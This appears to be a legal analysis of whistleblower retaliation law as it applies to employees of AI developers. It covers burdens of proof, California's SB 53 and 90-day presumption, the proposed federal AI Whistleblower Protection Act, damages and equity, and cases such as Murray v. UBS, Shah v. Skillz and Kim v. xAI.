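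Sarbanes-Oxley uses the two-step burden. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would too, and Gitau and colleagues count this among the bill's strengths. Other claims that Hanna or Ravi might bring have different rules. California courts require an employee who claims dismissal against public policy to show that the report was a substantial motivating reason for the dismissal. Dodd-Frank and New York's section 740 forbid retaliation "because" of a report and have no contributing-factor clause, so an employee may well have to prove but-for cause under those laws.

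### Lawson v. PPG

California enacted section 1102.6 in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. For years afterwards, many courts ignored it and used a method that the US Supreme Court devised for discrimination cases in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Under that method, the worker first presents basic evidence of retaliation. The employer must then give a lawful reason for what it did, but does not have to prove that the reason is true. Finally, the worker must prove that the reason is a pretext.

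Wallen Lawson (no connection to the Fidelity case) promoted PPG's paints in Lowe's hardware stores. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours no customer had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson refused and sent two anonymous reports to PPG's ethics hotline. The company investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Lawson's ratings fell and he missed his sales targets. PPG put him on an improvement plan and then dismissed him.

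A federal trial judge used *McDonnell Douglas* and ruled for PPG without a trial, because Lawson had not produced enough evidence that PPG was using his poor sales as a pretext. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asked the California Supreme Court which method was right. In January 2022 the state court answered unanimously that section 1102.6 governs these claims and that an employee need not prove pretext. The employee meets her burden by showing that retaliation contributed to the punishment, even if the employer's stated reason is genuine. The Ninth Circuit then revived Lawson's case.

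The ruling made a bad performance record a weaker defense for employers. If Lawson really was selling too little paint, that would probably have ended his case under the old method. After the ruling, PPG had to prove it very probable that it would have fired him for his sales figures alone. The ruling also makes it harder for a company to win before trial, because a judge can rule for the company at that stage only if any reasonable jury would have to find its evidence clear and convincing.

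Employers can still meet that standard. Later in 2022, in *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento*, a California appeals court upheld a judgment without trial against a county employee who said the county had punished her for reporting that it was giving her work below her job classification. The county had strong evidence that she was insubordinate, disrespectful and dishonest, and the court concluded that the county would have acted the same way if she had reported nothing.

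### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS. Securities rules required him to certify that his reports gave his own independent views. In late 2011 and early 2012, he told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, saying it was cutting staff. He sued under Sarbanes-Oxley and won a jury verdict of $903,300, and the court added $1.77 million for legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

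The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, a whistleblower must prove that the report was a contributing factor but need not prove retaliatory intent. The employer therefore need not be hostile. If Ravi's manager likes him but reluctantly dismisses him because the product team no longer wants to work with the author of that memo, the company has still retaliated.

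The Supreme Court left open what "contributing factor" means, and Murray lost his verdict again on that point. The trial judge had told jurors that Murray's report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In February 2025 a divided Second Circuit panel held that this instruction was too lenient and ordered a new trial. Judge Michael Park wrote that a contributing factor "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision".

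Murray asked the Supreme Court to hear his case again. His lawyers wrote in the *Murray v UBS Securities Petition* (2025) that eight federal appeals courts had adopted the definition that the Second Circuit rejected. UBS (2025) argued that the trial judge's wording let a jury find a bank liable even if the report had not caused the dismissal at all, and called the disagreement between the courts "pure semantics". Murray's lawyers replied in the *Murray Cert Reply* (2025) that an appeals court would hardly throw out a verdict over semantics. The justices refused to hear the case in November 2025 (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award*, 2025). Murray was left without the damages or the legal fees and faced a second trial more than thirteen years after his dismissal.

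The two definitions will often produce the same result. Suppose a committee has already voted to dismiss Ravi over the laptop when his manager, irritated by the memo, sends it an email urging dismissal. The email pushed toward dismissal but did not help cause it, so Ravi would fail the first step in New York. He might pass it in a court that uses the broader wording, but he would then probably lose at the second step, because the earlier vote shows that the company would have dismissed him anyway. The definition matters more when thin records leave it unclear how the decision was made. If the company cannot prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, the outcome depends on how easily the employee can pass the first step.

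This disagreement could carry over into AI cases. The federal AI bill borrows its burden of proof from the airline whistleblower statute, which the courts were interpreting in *Murray*. If Congress passes the bill without defining "contributing factor", an engineer in the New York office of Hanna's company would have to meet a stricter test than a colleague in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit uses the broader wording. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase either, so California's courts can choose their own definition, which will matter more to Hanna than the Second Circuit's.

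### California's 90-day presumption

SB 497, a California law in force since January 2024, creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if an employer takes a prohibited action against a worker within 90 days of the worker's protected activity, such as a complaint. A court must then assume retaliation unless the employer answers with evidence of its own.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add SB 497's presumption of retaliation to the federal bill. They describe SB 497 as treating any adverse action within 90 days of a protected activity as unlawful retaliation by default, which makes it sound broader than it is. The Legislature put the presumption in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, a general anti-retaliation provision, and in the state's equal pay law, but not in section 1102.5. A whistleblower can still use the presumption, because section 98.6 protects conduct covered by the chapter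 of the code that contains section 1102.5. Her lawyer would plead section 98.6 for the presumption and section 1102.5 for the two-step burden.

SB 53 claims probably do not get the presumption, because section 1107.1 has none of its own and belongs to a new chapter of the code that section 98.6 does not list. This hardly matters for Ravi, who gets the presumption because section 1102.5 covers his report of the skipped test. Hanna reported a danger but perhaps no violation, so she may have to prove causation without the presumption, even though the company dismissed her five weeks after her letter to the Attorney General, well inside the 90 days.

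SB 497 does not specify how much evidence an employer needs to rebut the presumption. California's Evidence Code has two kinds of rebuttable presumption. The weaker kind disappears as soon as the employer produces evidence from which a jury could find that it did not retaliate. The stronger kind requires the employer to prove that it did not. The code gives the stronger effect to presumptions that serve a public policy beyond settling the particular case, and a worker could argue that protecting people who complain is such a policy. An employer would answer that the presumption only makes causation easier to prove. Either way, the employer would rely on much the same evidence: a layoff list that it completed before the report, a disciplinary process already under way, or proof that nobody involved in the decision knew about the report.

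The presumption probably helps workers most early in a dispute. A worker who was punished soon after reporting, by a manager who knew about the report, can often show without the presumption that the report was a contributing factor. But she may have no internal documents when she first complains to the Labor Commissioner or tries to negotiate a settlement. With the presumption, the dates of the report and the punishment are enough to make the employer defend its decision. An employer can avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91 to punish her, though she could still use her other evidence. The EU whistleblower directive presumes causation without any 90-day limit.

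### Do these rules protect poor performers?

Employers object that a weak employee can use a report as insurance. A researcher who expects a bad review could send a memo about catastrophic risk, and his manager would then have to be able to justify every decision about him to a demanding standard. Many managers would rather keep him than risk a trial, and keeping a careless researcher on a safety team is itself dangerous. Research is also hard to measure, so a team leader may be right that someone has poor judgement but have little written evidence of it.

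UBS similarly warned the Supreme Court before the 2024 ruling that innocent employers would be liable for ordinary personnel decisions if workers did not have to prove retaliatory intent. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the court that the second step already protects those employers, because an employer is not liable if it proves that it would have made the same decision without the report. An employer may also go ahead with a plan it was already considering when it learned of a complaint. The court held in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a discrimination case, that doing so is no evidence of retaliation. The researcher in the example also needs reasonable cause for what he reports, so a baseless memo would not protect him.

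The employer is better placed than the worker to prove what would have happened without the report. It has the performance reviews, the messages between managers and the records of how it treated other employees, while a dismissed worker usually loses access to all of these within the hour.

Still, the objection is partly right. A rule that demands clear and convincing evidence will sometimes compensate people who would have lost their jobs anyway, as Ravi probably would have in the 60% example. Legislators accept that when they think it is worse to leave real retaliation unpunished. This seems a reasonable choice for reports about catastrophic risk, since missing one accurate warning is far worse than overpaying a few mediocre researchers. The argument is weaker for a small start-up that keeps few records, which could be a defendant under section 1102.5 or the federal bill. SB 53 itself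 binds only developers with enough money to train a frontier model, who can also afford to document their reasons for dismissing people.

### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by his lawyers Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, makes five claims: retaliation under section 1102.5, retaliation under section 98.6, dismissal against public policy, unfair competition, and breach of the duty of good faith that California law implies in contracts. It makes no claim under SB 53. xAI dismissed Kim on 15 September 2025, two weeks before the governor signed that act and more than three months before it took effect.

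Kim alleges that he began complaining about weak safety measures in December 2024, the month xAI promoted him. In July 2025 he proposed stronger tests for biological risks in Grok, the company's chatbot. In August he sent the legal department a written report that Grok discriminated against some racial groups. His supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, also received a copy. On Friday 12 September Kim briefed Musk on the work and planned to demonstrate it the following week. On Monday evening Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him.

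These are only allegations. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, said that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The press has reported no ruling in the case since.

If Kim can prove what he alleges, his evidence on the first step is strong. Ba knew about the reports and made the decision himself, so Kim would not need the cat's paw theory. The dismissal came one working day after the briefing. According to the complaint, Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, joined the dismissal meeting by phone to object, and later told Kim that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for the dismissal. Hendrycks could testify to that directly. Section 98.6 may also help, since the complaints of July, August and September fall within 90 days of the dismissal, although those of December and January do not.

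xAI could answer that Ba had listened to Kim's complaints for nine months without dismissing him, which suggests that something else changed in September. Kim would reply that what changed was the written report and the coming demonstration. The complaint also pleads that xAI acted because it believed he would disclose violations, which section 1102.5 covers as well. xAI might do better to attack an earlier element of the claim. Kim has to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting violations of law, and some of his complaints sound more like warnings about a dangerous product. His lawyers cite a federal ban on spreading bomb-making information, California's consumer protection laws and a state policy statement on AI.

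His fifth claim alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity compensation from vesting. Under a but-for test, this second motive could weaken his whistleblower claims, since xAI could argue that it would have dismissed him to save the shares regardless of what he reported. It does him little harm under section 1102.6, because the report need only have contributed to the dismissal, and a company could hardly call avoiding payment of an employee's shares a legitimate reason.

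SB 53 would not have made causation easier for Kim to prove, because its burden rule is almost the same as the one in section 1102.6. But if he was a covered employee, it would have let him rely on reports of the danger that Grok would help someone make a biological weapon, without naming a law that xAI had broken.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that they were dismissed over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled information.

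OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the AI safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

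Korbak gave the most specific account of the reasons. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

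Press coverage up to 11 October mentioned no lawsuit or agency complaint by any of the three. Under section 1102.5, they could still complain to the Labor Commissioner until the autumn of 2027 and sue for damages until the autumn of 2029.

If they sued, they would first need to identify a protected disclosure, and the public accounts do not clearly describe one. Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 lists an outside evaluator like METR among the permitted recipients. Disagreeing with the company about safety is not enough unless the employee also disclosed a suspected violation or, under SB 53, a catastrophic danger. But safety researchers often report such concerns to their managers in writing. If any of the three reported a suspected violation internally after the Hugging Face incident, the report would probably fall within the 90 days before the dismissals.

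OpenAI would then have to show that it would have dismissed the researchers for the information-sharing alone. This resembles Ravi's case, except that the rule-breaking is itself in dispute. The court would look at what the policy said, who had approved the contacts with METR, and how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. According to the letter, colleagues are now afraid to work in ways that were "an integral part of working at OpenAI" until the dismissals. If the researchers could prove that others routinely shared similar information and kept their jobs, OpenAI would struggle to meet the clear and convincing standard. OpenAI would probably win if its investigation found that the researchers had sent out material they knew was off limits and it had dismissed others for the same thing, even if some managers were glad to see them go.

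## What a successful employee recovers

An employee who proves retaliation still has to prove the harm it caused her. Statutes differ in what they let her recover, such as lost pay, distress and legal fees. At an AI company, the largest item is usually pay, about half of which may be in shares that are hard to value.

### Lost pay

Back pay is what the employee would have earned between the retaliation and the judgment, including bonuses and benefits. The court deducts what she earned elsewhere in that time, or could have earned with reasonable effort (the mitigation offset). If she doesn't look for work for two years, the company can ask the court to deduct what she could have earned, but it has to prove that suitable jobs existed.

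Hanna need not accept just any job. In *Parker v. Twentieth Century-Fox* (1970), the studio had cancelled a musical that was to star Shirley MacLaine and offered her a western for the same fee. MacLaine turned it down, and the California Supreme Court let her collect the fee because the western was different and inferior work. Hanna could likewise refuse a job testing advertising software. She would take more of a risk by joining a safety non-profit for $150,000 if a rival developer would have paid her three times as much, because the company could ask the court to deduct the rival's salary instead of the one she received.

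Front pay covers an employee's future losses when returning to her old job isn't practicable. The court estimates how long she will earn less than she would have in that job, then reduces the total because she gets the money early. Predicting ten years of pay at an AI company is close to guesswork, so a court will probably allow a much shorter period.

Dodd-Frank and the False Claims Act double back pay, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would too. The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, also protects employees who try to stop the fraud, so it could help an engineer whose company lied about a model it sold to the Pentagon. None of the three doubles front pay, so a slow case can raise the award. Each month that passes before judgment turns a month of front pay into doubled back pay.

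### Distress, punishment, interest and fees

Compensatory damages can cover losses other than pay, such as the cost of moving for a new job, a damaged reputation and emotional distress. Trevor Murray won $250,000 for harm of this kind in his verdict against UBS, but he lost the verdict on appeal.

Punitive damages are harder to get. California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of "oppression, fraud, or malice". If the employer is a corporation, the employee must also show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it. A managing agent is someone with substantial authority over company policy, so a team leader's malice is not enough. Devin Kim would meet this second requirement more easily than most employees, since he says that a co-founder of xAI dismissed him, but he would still have to prove oppression, fraud or malice.

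Interest compensates the employee for the delay in payment. California's usual rate outside contract cases is 7% a year, without compounding. In Sarbanes-Oxley cases, the Labor Department uses the rate the IRS charges on late tax payments, compounded daily.

Legal fees can decide whether a case is worth bringing. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, and Murray's lawyers cost nearly twice what the jury awarded him. California's Legislature added a fee clause to section 1102.5 in 2020. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, legislators were not convinced by the objection that it would encourage employees to sue instead of settling. Only employees can recover fees under the clause, whereas under New York's section 740 a court can also make an employee pay the company's fees if her case had no basis in law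 or fact.

| Law | Back pay | Front pay | Distress | Punitive damages | Interest | Legal fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (section 1107.1) | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably, for malice | Probably | Court may award |
| Section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for malice | Usually | Court may award |
| Dismissal against public policy (Tameny) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for malice | Usually | Generally no |
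| New York section 740 | Yes | Yes, in place of the job | Not listed | Yes, for willful, malicious or wanton violations | Usually | Yes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | Usually | Yes, in most courts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dodd-Frank | Doubled | Not listed | Not listed | No | Yes | Yes |
| False Claims Act | Doubled | Usually | Yes, in most courts | No | Yes, on back pay | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Doubled | Probably | Probably | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

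Several entries depend on how judges have read short phrases. Sarbanes-Oxley and the False Claims Act both provide for "special damages", and federal appeals courts have read that phrase to include emotional distress. The bill's text from US Congress allows "compensatory damages", without limiting them, and "any other appropriate remedy". This wording should be broad enough to cover emotional distress and front pay.

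Section 1102.5 mentions only attorney's fees and the civil penalty of up to $10,000, but it allows for "other remedies available". Section 1105, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1105* (2023), preserves an injured employee's right to recover damages for a violation of the same chapter. Advocate's *The profound potency of Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*, an article for lawyers, cites a 2019 appeals court decision that allows all tort damages, including punitive damages. It also says the deadline for seeking the penalty is probably one year, in which case an employee who sued in the third year would be able to recover only damages and not the penalty.

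### What SB 53 itself grants

Section 1107.1 expressly grants a successful employee only legal fees and injunctions. The text on FindLaw does not mention back pay, distress damages or punitive damages. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised this omission and predicted litigation over what relief employees can get.

The omission probably matters less than it appears. Under an old California rule, a person with a statutory right to sue can get all the ordinary civil remedies unless the Legislature intended otherwise. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Commodore Home Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1982). Two Black employees said Commodore had dismissed them because of their race, and they asked for punitive damages under the state's discrimination statute. The statute mentioned only attorney's fees and costs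 for cases in court. Commodore argued that the Legislature had excluded all other remedies by naming fees. The court disagreed by five votes to two, reasoning that the fee clause was there only to displace the normal rule that each side pays its own lawyers.

Section 1107.1 has a similar fee clause and also does not mention damages. But an AI company would have a better argument than Commodore had. Under a competing rule, when a statute creates a new right and provides remedies for it, those remedies are exclusive. The court in *Commodore* found that rule irrelevant because the discrimination statute did not identify the remedies available in court. SB 53 does identify one, the injunction. In *Brewer v. Premier Golf Properties* (2008), a California appeals court applied the exclusivity rule to refuse punitive damages for missed meal breaks and faulty pay slips. The company could also argue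 that section 1105 does not help the employee, because SB 53's protections are in a different chapter of the Labor Code.

Hanna's answers seem stronger. Most of section 1107.1's injunction provisions concern temporary orders that last until the case is decided, which suggests that the Legislature expected a further remedy at the end. The exclusivity rule also has an exception for inadequate remedies, and an injunction cannot restore two years of lost salary. Finally, the section makes its remedies "cumulative" with those under all other California laws, which would be odd if the Legislature meant to exclude ordinary remedies.

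A careful lawyer would still not rely on section 1107.1 alone. Hanna can also sue for dismissal against public policy, known as a Tameny claim after Gordon Tameny's 1980 case, and seek lost pay, damages for distress and punitive damages. SB 53 can supply the public policy. Luskin wonders whether "other laws" includes judge-made claims like this one. It very likely does, since the California Supreme Court held in *Rojo v. Kliger* (1990) that even the state's detailed discrimination statute left such claims intact. Luskin also points out that AI employees can bring Tameny claims without meeting SB 53's demanding thresholds.

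Tameny claims are mainly for dismissals, so Hanna would have to depend more on the statutes if the company had kept her on but cut off her access to new models. Tameny claims also don't normally cover legal fees, so her lawyer would plead the Tameny claim for the damages and section 1107.1 for the fees, and add section 1102.5 if she had also reported a violation. Winning on all three would not triple her back pay, because a court compensates the same loss only once.

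### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Hanna's old job paid $280,000 a year in cash and $277,000 in equity. The total of $557,000 is the median Gitau and colleagues report for engineers at Anthropic, based on self-reported data. Nine months after her dismissal, she finds a new job that pays $260,000 a year in cash and $140,000 in equity. The court gives judgment 24 months after the dismissal, when she has been in the new job for 15 months.

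| | Cash only | Cash and equity |
|---|---|---|
| What the old job would have paid over 24 months | $560,000 | $1,114,000 |
| What the new job paid over 15 months | $325,000 | $500,000 |
| Net back pay | $235,000 | $614,000 |
| Net back pay, doubled | $470,000 | $1,228,000 |

Under California law she would recover the net figure once. If the court counts equity, interest at 7% would add roughly $56,000. She still earns $157,000 a year less than before, so three years of front pay would add $471,000 before discounting to present value. Under the federal bill she would recover the doubled figure, plus interest and any front pay.

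The doubled figures apply if the court deducts her new earnings before doubling what is left. If the court doubled first, she would receive $1,728,000 with equity, which is $500,000 more, because her new earnings would be subtracted only once. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a False Claims Act fraud case, the US Supreme Court doubled the government's losses before subtracting the compensation the government had already received, so an employee has some precedent for asking a court to treat her back pay the same way.

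The bill's wording makes it difficult to argue for doubling back pay before deducting other earnings. It grants twice the back pay "otherwise owed", and a court would otherwise order the company to pay the net amount. Dodd-Frank uses the same phrase. The False Claims Act grants "2 times the amount of back pay", without "otherwise owed", which leaves an employee slightly more room to argue. But back pay in employment law ordinarily means the loss after other earnings, so Hanna should plan on $1,228,000.

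She may recover far less if she finds a new job quickly or at higher pay. If a competitor hires her after one month at the same pay, her net back pay is about $46,000 including equity, or $93,000 after doubling. If the competitor instead pays her $600,000 a year, she earns $1,150,000 by the date of judgment. That is more than the old job would have paid, so there may be no back pay to double. The doubling rule therefore gives less to the employees whom rivals most want to hire than to someone whom other developers avoid as a troublemaker, or to a foreign researcher who cannot easily change sponsors.

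### Equity and *Shah v. Skillz*

Hanna's doubled award is $758,000 larger if the court counts equity. AI companies grant equity in several forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of a share. OpenAI has also used profit participation units, which give employees a claim on profits. All three normally vest over several years.

Equity that vested before the dismissal already belongs to the employee, subject to the terms of the plan. If the company cancels it without a right to do so, she can sue for breach of contract as well as retaliation. Unvested equity is harder to recover, because she had not yet earned it when she lost her job. She can argue that she would have earned it had the company not retaliated, just as she would have earned next month's salary. The company can answer that she might have left anyway, or that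 the shares might turn out to be worthless.

The terms of a company's stock option plan can greatly affect what a dismissed employee loses. Gautam Shah joined Skillz, a mobile gaming company, in 2015 and accepted less cash in return for options. In January 2018 he asked for a promotion and higher pay. Within a week an executive had his emails searched, and the search showed that he had forwarded a confidential business report to his personal account. The company dismissed him for cause that day. Its plan gave employees dismissed without cause three months to exercise their vested options, but those dismissed for cause lost them immediately, so Shah lost about 60,000. Skillz went public in December 2020, opening at $17.89 a share.

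Shah sued, and a jury found that the alleged cause for the dismissal was a pretext. The parties then disputed the date on which to value the options. The company's expert valued them at the time of the dismissal, using a tax appraisal of $1.12 a share, and reached $41,032. Shah's expert used prices after the flotation and reached about $11.5 million. The jury awarded slightly more than that, and the trial judge cut it to $4.36 million. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc* (2024), the California Court of Appeal approved the later valuation date and raised the award to $6,694,000.

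The court also held that stock options are not "wages" under California's Labor Code, because they are rights to buy shares, not amounts of money. This defeated Shah's retaliation and wrongful termination claims, so he could not recover punitive damages or legal fees. The court distinguished restricted stock, whose value can be determined when the employee receives it. The California Supreme Court had treated restricted stock as wages in an earlier case, though the employer there did not dispute the point.

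Gitau and colleagues cite the wages ruling as a reason to doubt whether whistleblowers can recover equity, but it threatens Hanna's claim less than that suggests. Shah said that Skillz had punished him for asserting his right to his options, so his retaliation claim depended on the Labor Code's protection of wages. Hanna's claim depends on her report about a dangerous model. She would ask for her lost options as damages, and courts can compensate losses other than wages. The ruling on valuation dates helps her, although it came in a contract case. If her company's shares tripled in value between her dismissal and a flotation, she could argue for the higher price.

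Ravi Menon is at greater risk of a dispute like the one in *Shah* because he copied test transcripts to his laptop. If his company calls this cause for dismissal, it may be able to cancel his vested options at once. He would then have to show that it lacked cause, or win his retaliation claim and ask for the options as damages.

Under the federal bill, an employer could use the reasoning in *Shah* to argue that options are not "back pay" either and so should not be doubled. Even if a judge accepted this, Hanna could still claim the equity as compensatory damages, which the bill doesn't double. On the figures above, she would get $470,000 for her cash pay and $379,000 for her equity, or $849,000 in all. That is $379,000 less than if the court doubled the equity too.

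Gitau and colleagues think the bill as introduced probably already covers lost equity, vested and unvested, though they note there is little case law. They would specify that doubled back pay includes "equity or equity-like compensation". Without this, they argue, a remedy might cover only 20% to 30% of an employee's real loss, and the most senior staff, who are best placed to spot violations, would have the most reason to keep quiet. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence that expressly defines clawing back equity as retaliation. They point out that employees of private developers often depend on company-organised sales to turn shares into cash, so a company can threaten their savings without dismissing anyone.

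Naming equity would help, but the proposed wording still refers to compensation "otherwise owed", and a company could argue that it never owed unvested shares. The wording also sets no date for valuing the shares. In *Shah* the choice of date changed the amount by millions of dollars, and doubling the award would double that difference. Employers could fairly object to paying double for a rise in the share price, which has nothing to do with the retaliation. Congress could meet much of this objection by doubling only the cash and awarding the equity once, at a value fixed by rule. It could also let the employee take the shares instead of their cash value. Gitau and colleagues suggest something similar for front pay, through faster vesting.

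### Double back pay or punitive damages

The federal bill does not list punitive damages, and some of its supporters think it is better without them. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that double back pay serves a similar purpose and spares employees the "extremely heavy burden" of proving a case for punitive damages. Hanna's case supports this argument, because she might prove that her report contributed to the decision but find no evidence of malice by anyone senior, which double back pay would not require.

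The amount of doubled back pay depends on the employee's lost pay, not on how badly the company behaved. An executive's intent to hide a dangerous test result doesn't increase it, so an employee who is fired for that reason and finds a new job the next month may recover little back pay. If the company harasses her or shuts her out of her work without cutting her salary, there is no back pay to double, and compensatory damages would be her main remedy. Gitau and colleagues also doubt that such sums matter to the largest developers. For a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, a $600,000 payout equals 0.01% of that spending, which they say barely registers.

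Employers can make the opposite complaint, that a manager who dismissed Ravi reluctantly would cost the company the same multiple as one who acted out of spite. The extra payment is a windfall to Ravi if the award for his actual losses has made him whole. The best reply is that such awards rarely make people whole. They leave out losses that are hard to prove, such as a promotion Ravi would probably have won. He also owes tax on the lump sum and has to live without the money until the case ends.

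Congress could provide both remedies and let the employee try to prove malice. A California employee could often combine them already by adding a state claim to the federal one.

### Verdicts and what survived on appeal

Sanford Wadler, general counsel of Bio-Rad, a California maker of laboratory equipment, said the company dismissed him in 2013 for reporting suspected bribery in China to the board's audit committee. In 2017 a federal jury awarded him $2.96 million in back pay and $5 million in punitive damages. The judge doubled the back pay under Dodd-Frank.

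The Ninth Circuit removed the doubling in 2019 because Wadler had reported only inside the company, which the Supreme Court had by then held was not enough for Dodd-Frank protection in *Digital Realty v. Somers*. The appeals court also set aside his Sarbanes-Oxley verdict because the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly. But it upheld his Tameny claim, so he kept the single back pay and the $5 million. For a Californian with evidence of malice, the judge-made claim was worth more than either federal statute.

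Alki David, the head of Alki David Productions, dismissed Karl Zirpel, the company's vice president of operations, after Zirpel raised safety violations. According to Justia's *Zirpel v. Alki David Productions, Inc*, a jury awarded Zirpel $368,717 for economic losses, $700,000 for distress and $6 million in punitive damages under section 1102.5 and another section of the Labor Code. An appeals court upheld the full award in 2023.

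The punitive damages were more than five times the rest of the award. The US Supreme Court has said that ratios of ten or more will rarely be constitutional, so this one was in the upper half of the usual range. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *employee wins 7m on claims that he was fired for reporting code* lists the conduct that persuaded the appeals court the award was not excessive. David had screamed obscenities at Zirpel in front of colleagues, used a slur about his sexual orientation and stood so close that he spat in his face. Few AI companies are likely to leave evidence like that, so a lawyer for Hanna would have to look for malice in internal messages about why the company wanted her gone.

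A Los Angeles jury awarded even more to Talbert Mitchell, who sued a union, SEIU Local 721. Lawzilla reports that he won over $2 million in compensatory damages and $6.1 million in punitive damages, and that an appeals court affirmed the judgment with modifications. His claims included disability and medical leave discrimination as well as whistleblower retaliation, so the total is a poor guide to what a whistleblower claim alone would bring.

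Large awards like these attract attention but are a poor guide to the typical case. Johnathan Slone, a doctor, sued El Centro Regional Medical Center under a California statute for health workers, alleging that it had retaliated against him for reporting concerns about patient care. Proskauer's *Slone v. El Centro Reg'l Med. Ctr* (2025) recounts that the judge found no retaliation after a four-day trial without a jury. The judge also found that Slone had no economic or other damages even if the hospital had retaliated, and an appeals court agreed on both points in 2024. An AI researcher who moved straight to a better-paid job could also struggle to show damages. Even if she proved retaliation, she might be able to claim only for distress.

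## Getting the job back, and court orders before trial

Reinstatement returns an employee to the job she lost, whereas back pay compensates her for losing it. If Hanna Weiss returned to testing unreleased models, she could check whether the company had fixed the one she warned about, and her colleagues would see that she was back at work after reporting it.

A court or agency can order final reinstatement once an employee has won. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would require it in every successful case, with the seniority the employee would otherwise have had. In California, section 1107.1 allows permanent injunctions, which a judge could use to make the company take Hanna back. But winning can take more than a decade. Georgia Power dismissed Marvin Hobby, a nuclear manager, in 1990, and the Labor Department's review board ordered his reinstatement in 2001. An AI researcher who returned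 after even two years would find unfamiliar models and a team that had learned to work without her.

Some laws therefore allow an earlier, provisional return. The official or judge who orders it doesn't yet know who is right.

| Order | What the employee must show | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Final reinstatement | That the employer retaliated, on all the evidence | Usually years |
| Preliminary reinstatement by the Labor Department (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Reasonable cause to believe the complaint has merit | 60 days on paper, 20 months in a recent case |
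| Temporary reinstatement (Mine Act) | That the complaint is not frivolous | Weeks |
| Temporary injunction from a California court (SB 53 or section 1102.5) | Reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated | Days or weeks, if the court has time |

### The injunction under SB 53

Before granting a pretrial injunction, a judge usually asks how likely the claimant is to win and whether she will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, meaning harm that money can't compensate for later. Dismissed employees tend to fail on the second point. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that a temporary loss of income is not normally irreparable, because a court can award the wages afterwards.

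The employer's harm can then look worse than the employee's. In May 2010, a federal judge ordered a Tennessee bank to reinstate its former chief financial officer, according to the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest*. The bank argued that his return would cause irreversible disruption, while back pay and interest could fully compensate him if he won. An appeals court suspended the order six days after the judge issued it.

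The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 306* (2017) dropped the irreparable-harm requirement for whistleblowers by adding sections 1102.61 and 1102.62 to the Labor Code. Goodwin's *California Retaliation Law Altered to Favor Employees* (2017), a law firm note, warned that employers might have to work alongside a reinstated employee for the many months a case can take. SB 53 closely follows the 2017 wording.

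Under section 1107.1, as FindLaw publishes it, a covered employee can ask for a court order before trial herself, as part of a lawsuit or administrative proceeding under the section. She can file her petition in the superior court of any county where the retaliation happened or the company does business, and she must notify the company. California judges can hear an urgent request on a day's notice, but an ordinary motion needs at least 16 court days' notice, and a busy court may take much longer to hear it.

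She must then show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, which is far less than proving her case. Her memo and the five-week gap between her letter and her dismissal might be enough, if she also had some evidence that the people who dismissed her knew about either report. The company would produce its reorganisation plan. The section doesn't specify whether the judge should hold that plan to the clear and convincing standard at this stage or leave that question for trial, and the answer could decide many petitions.

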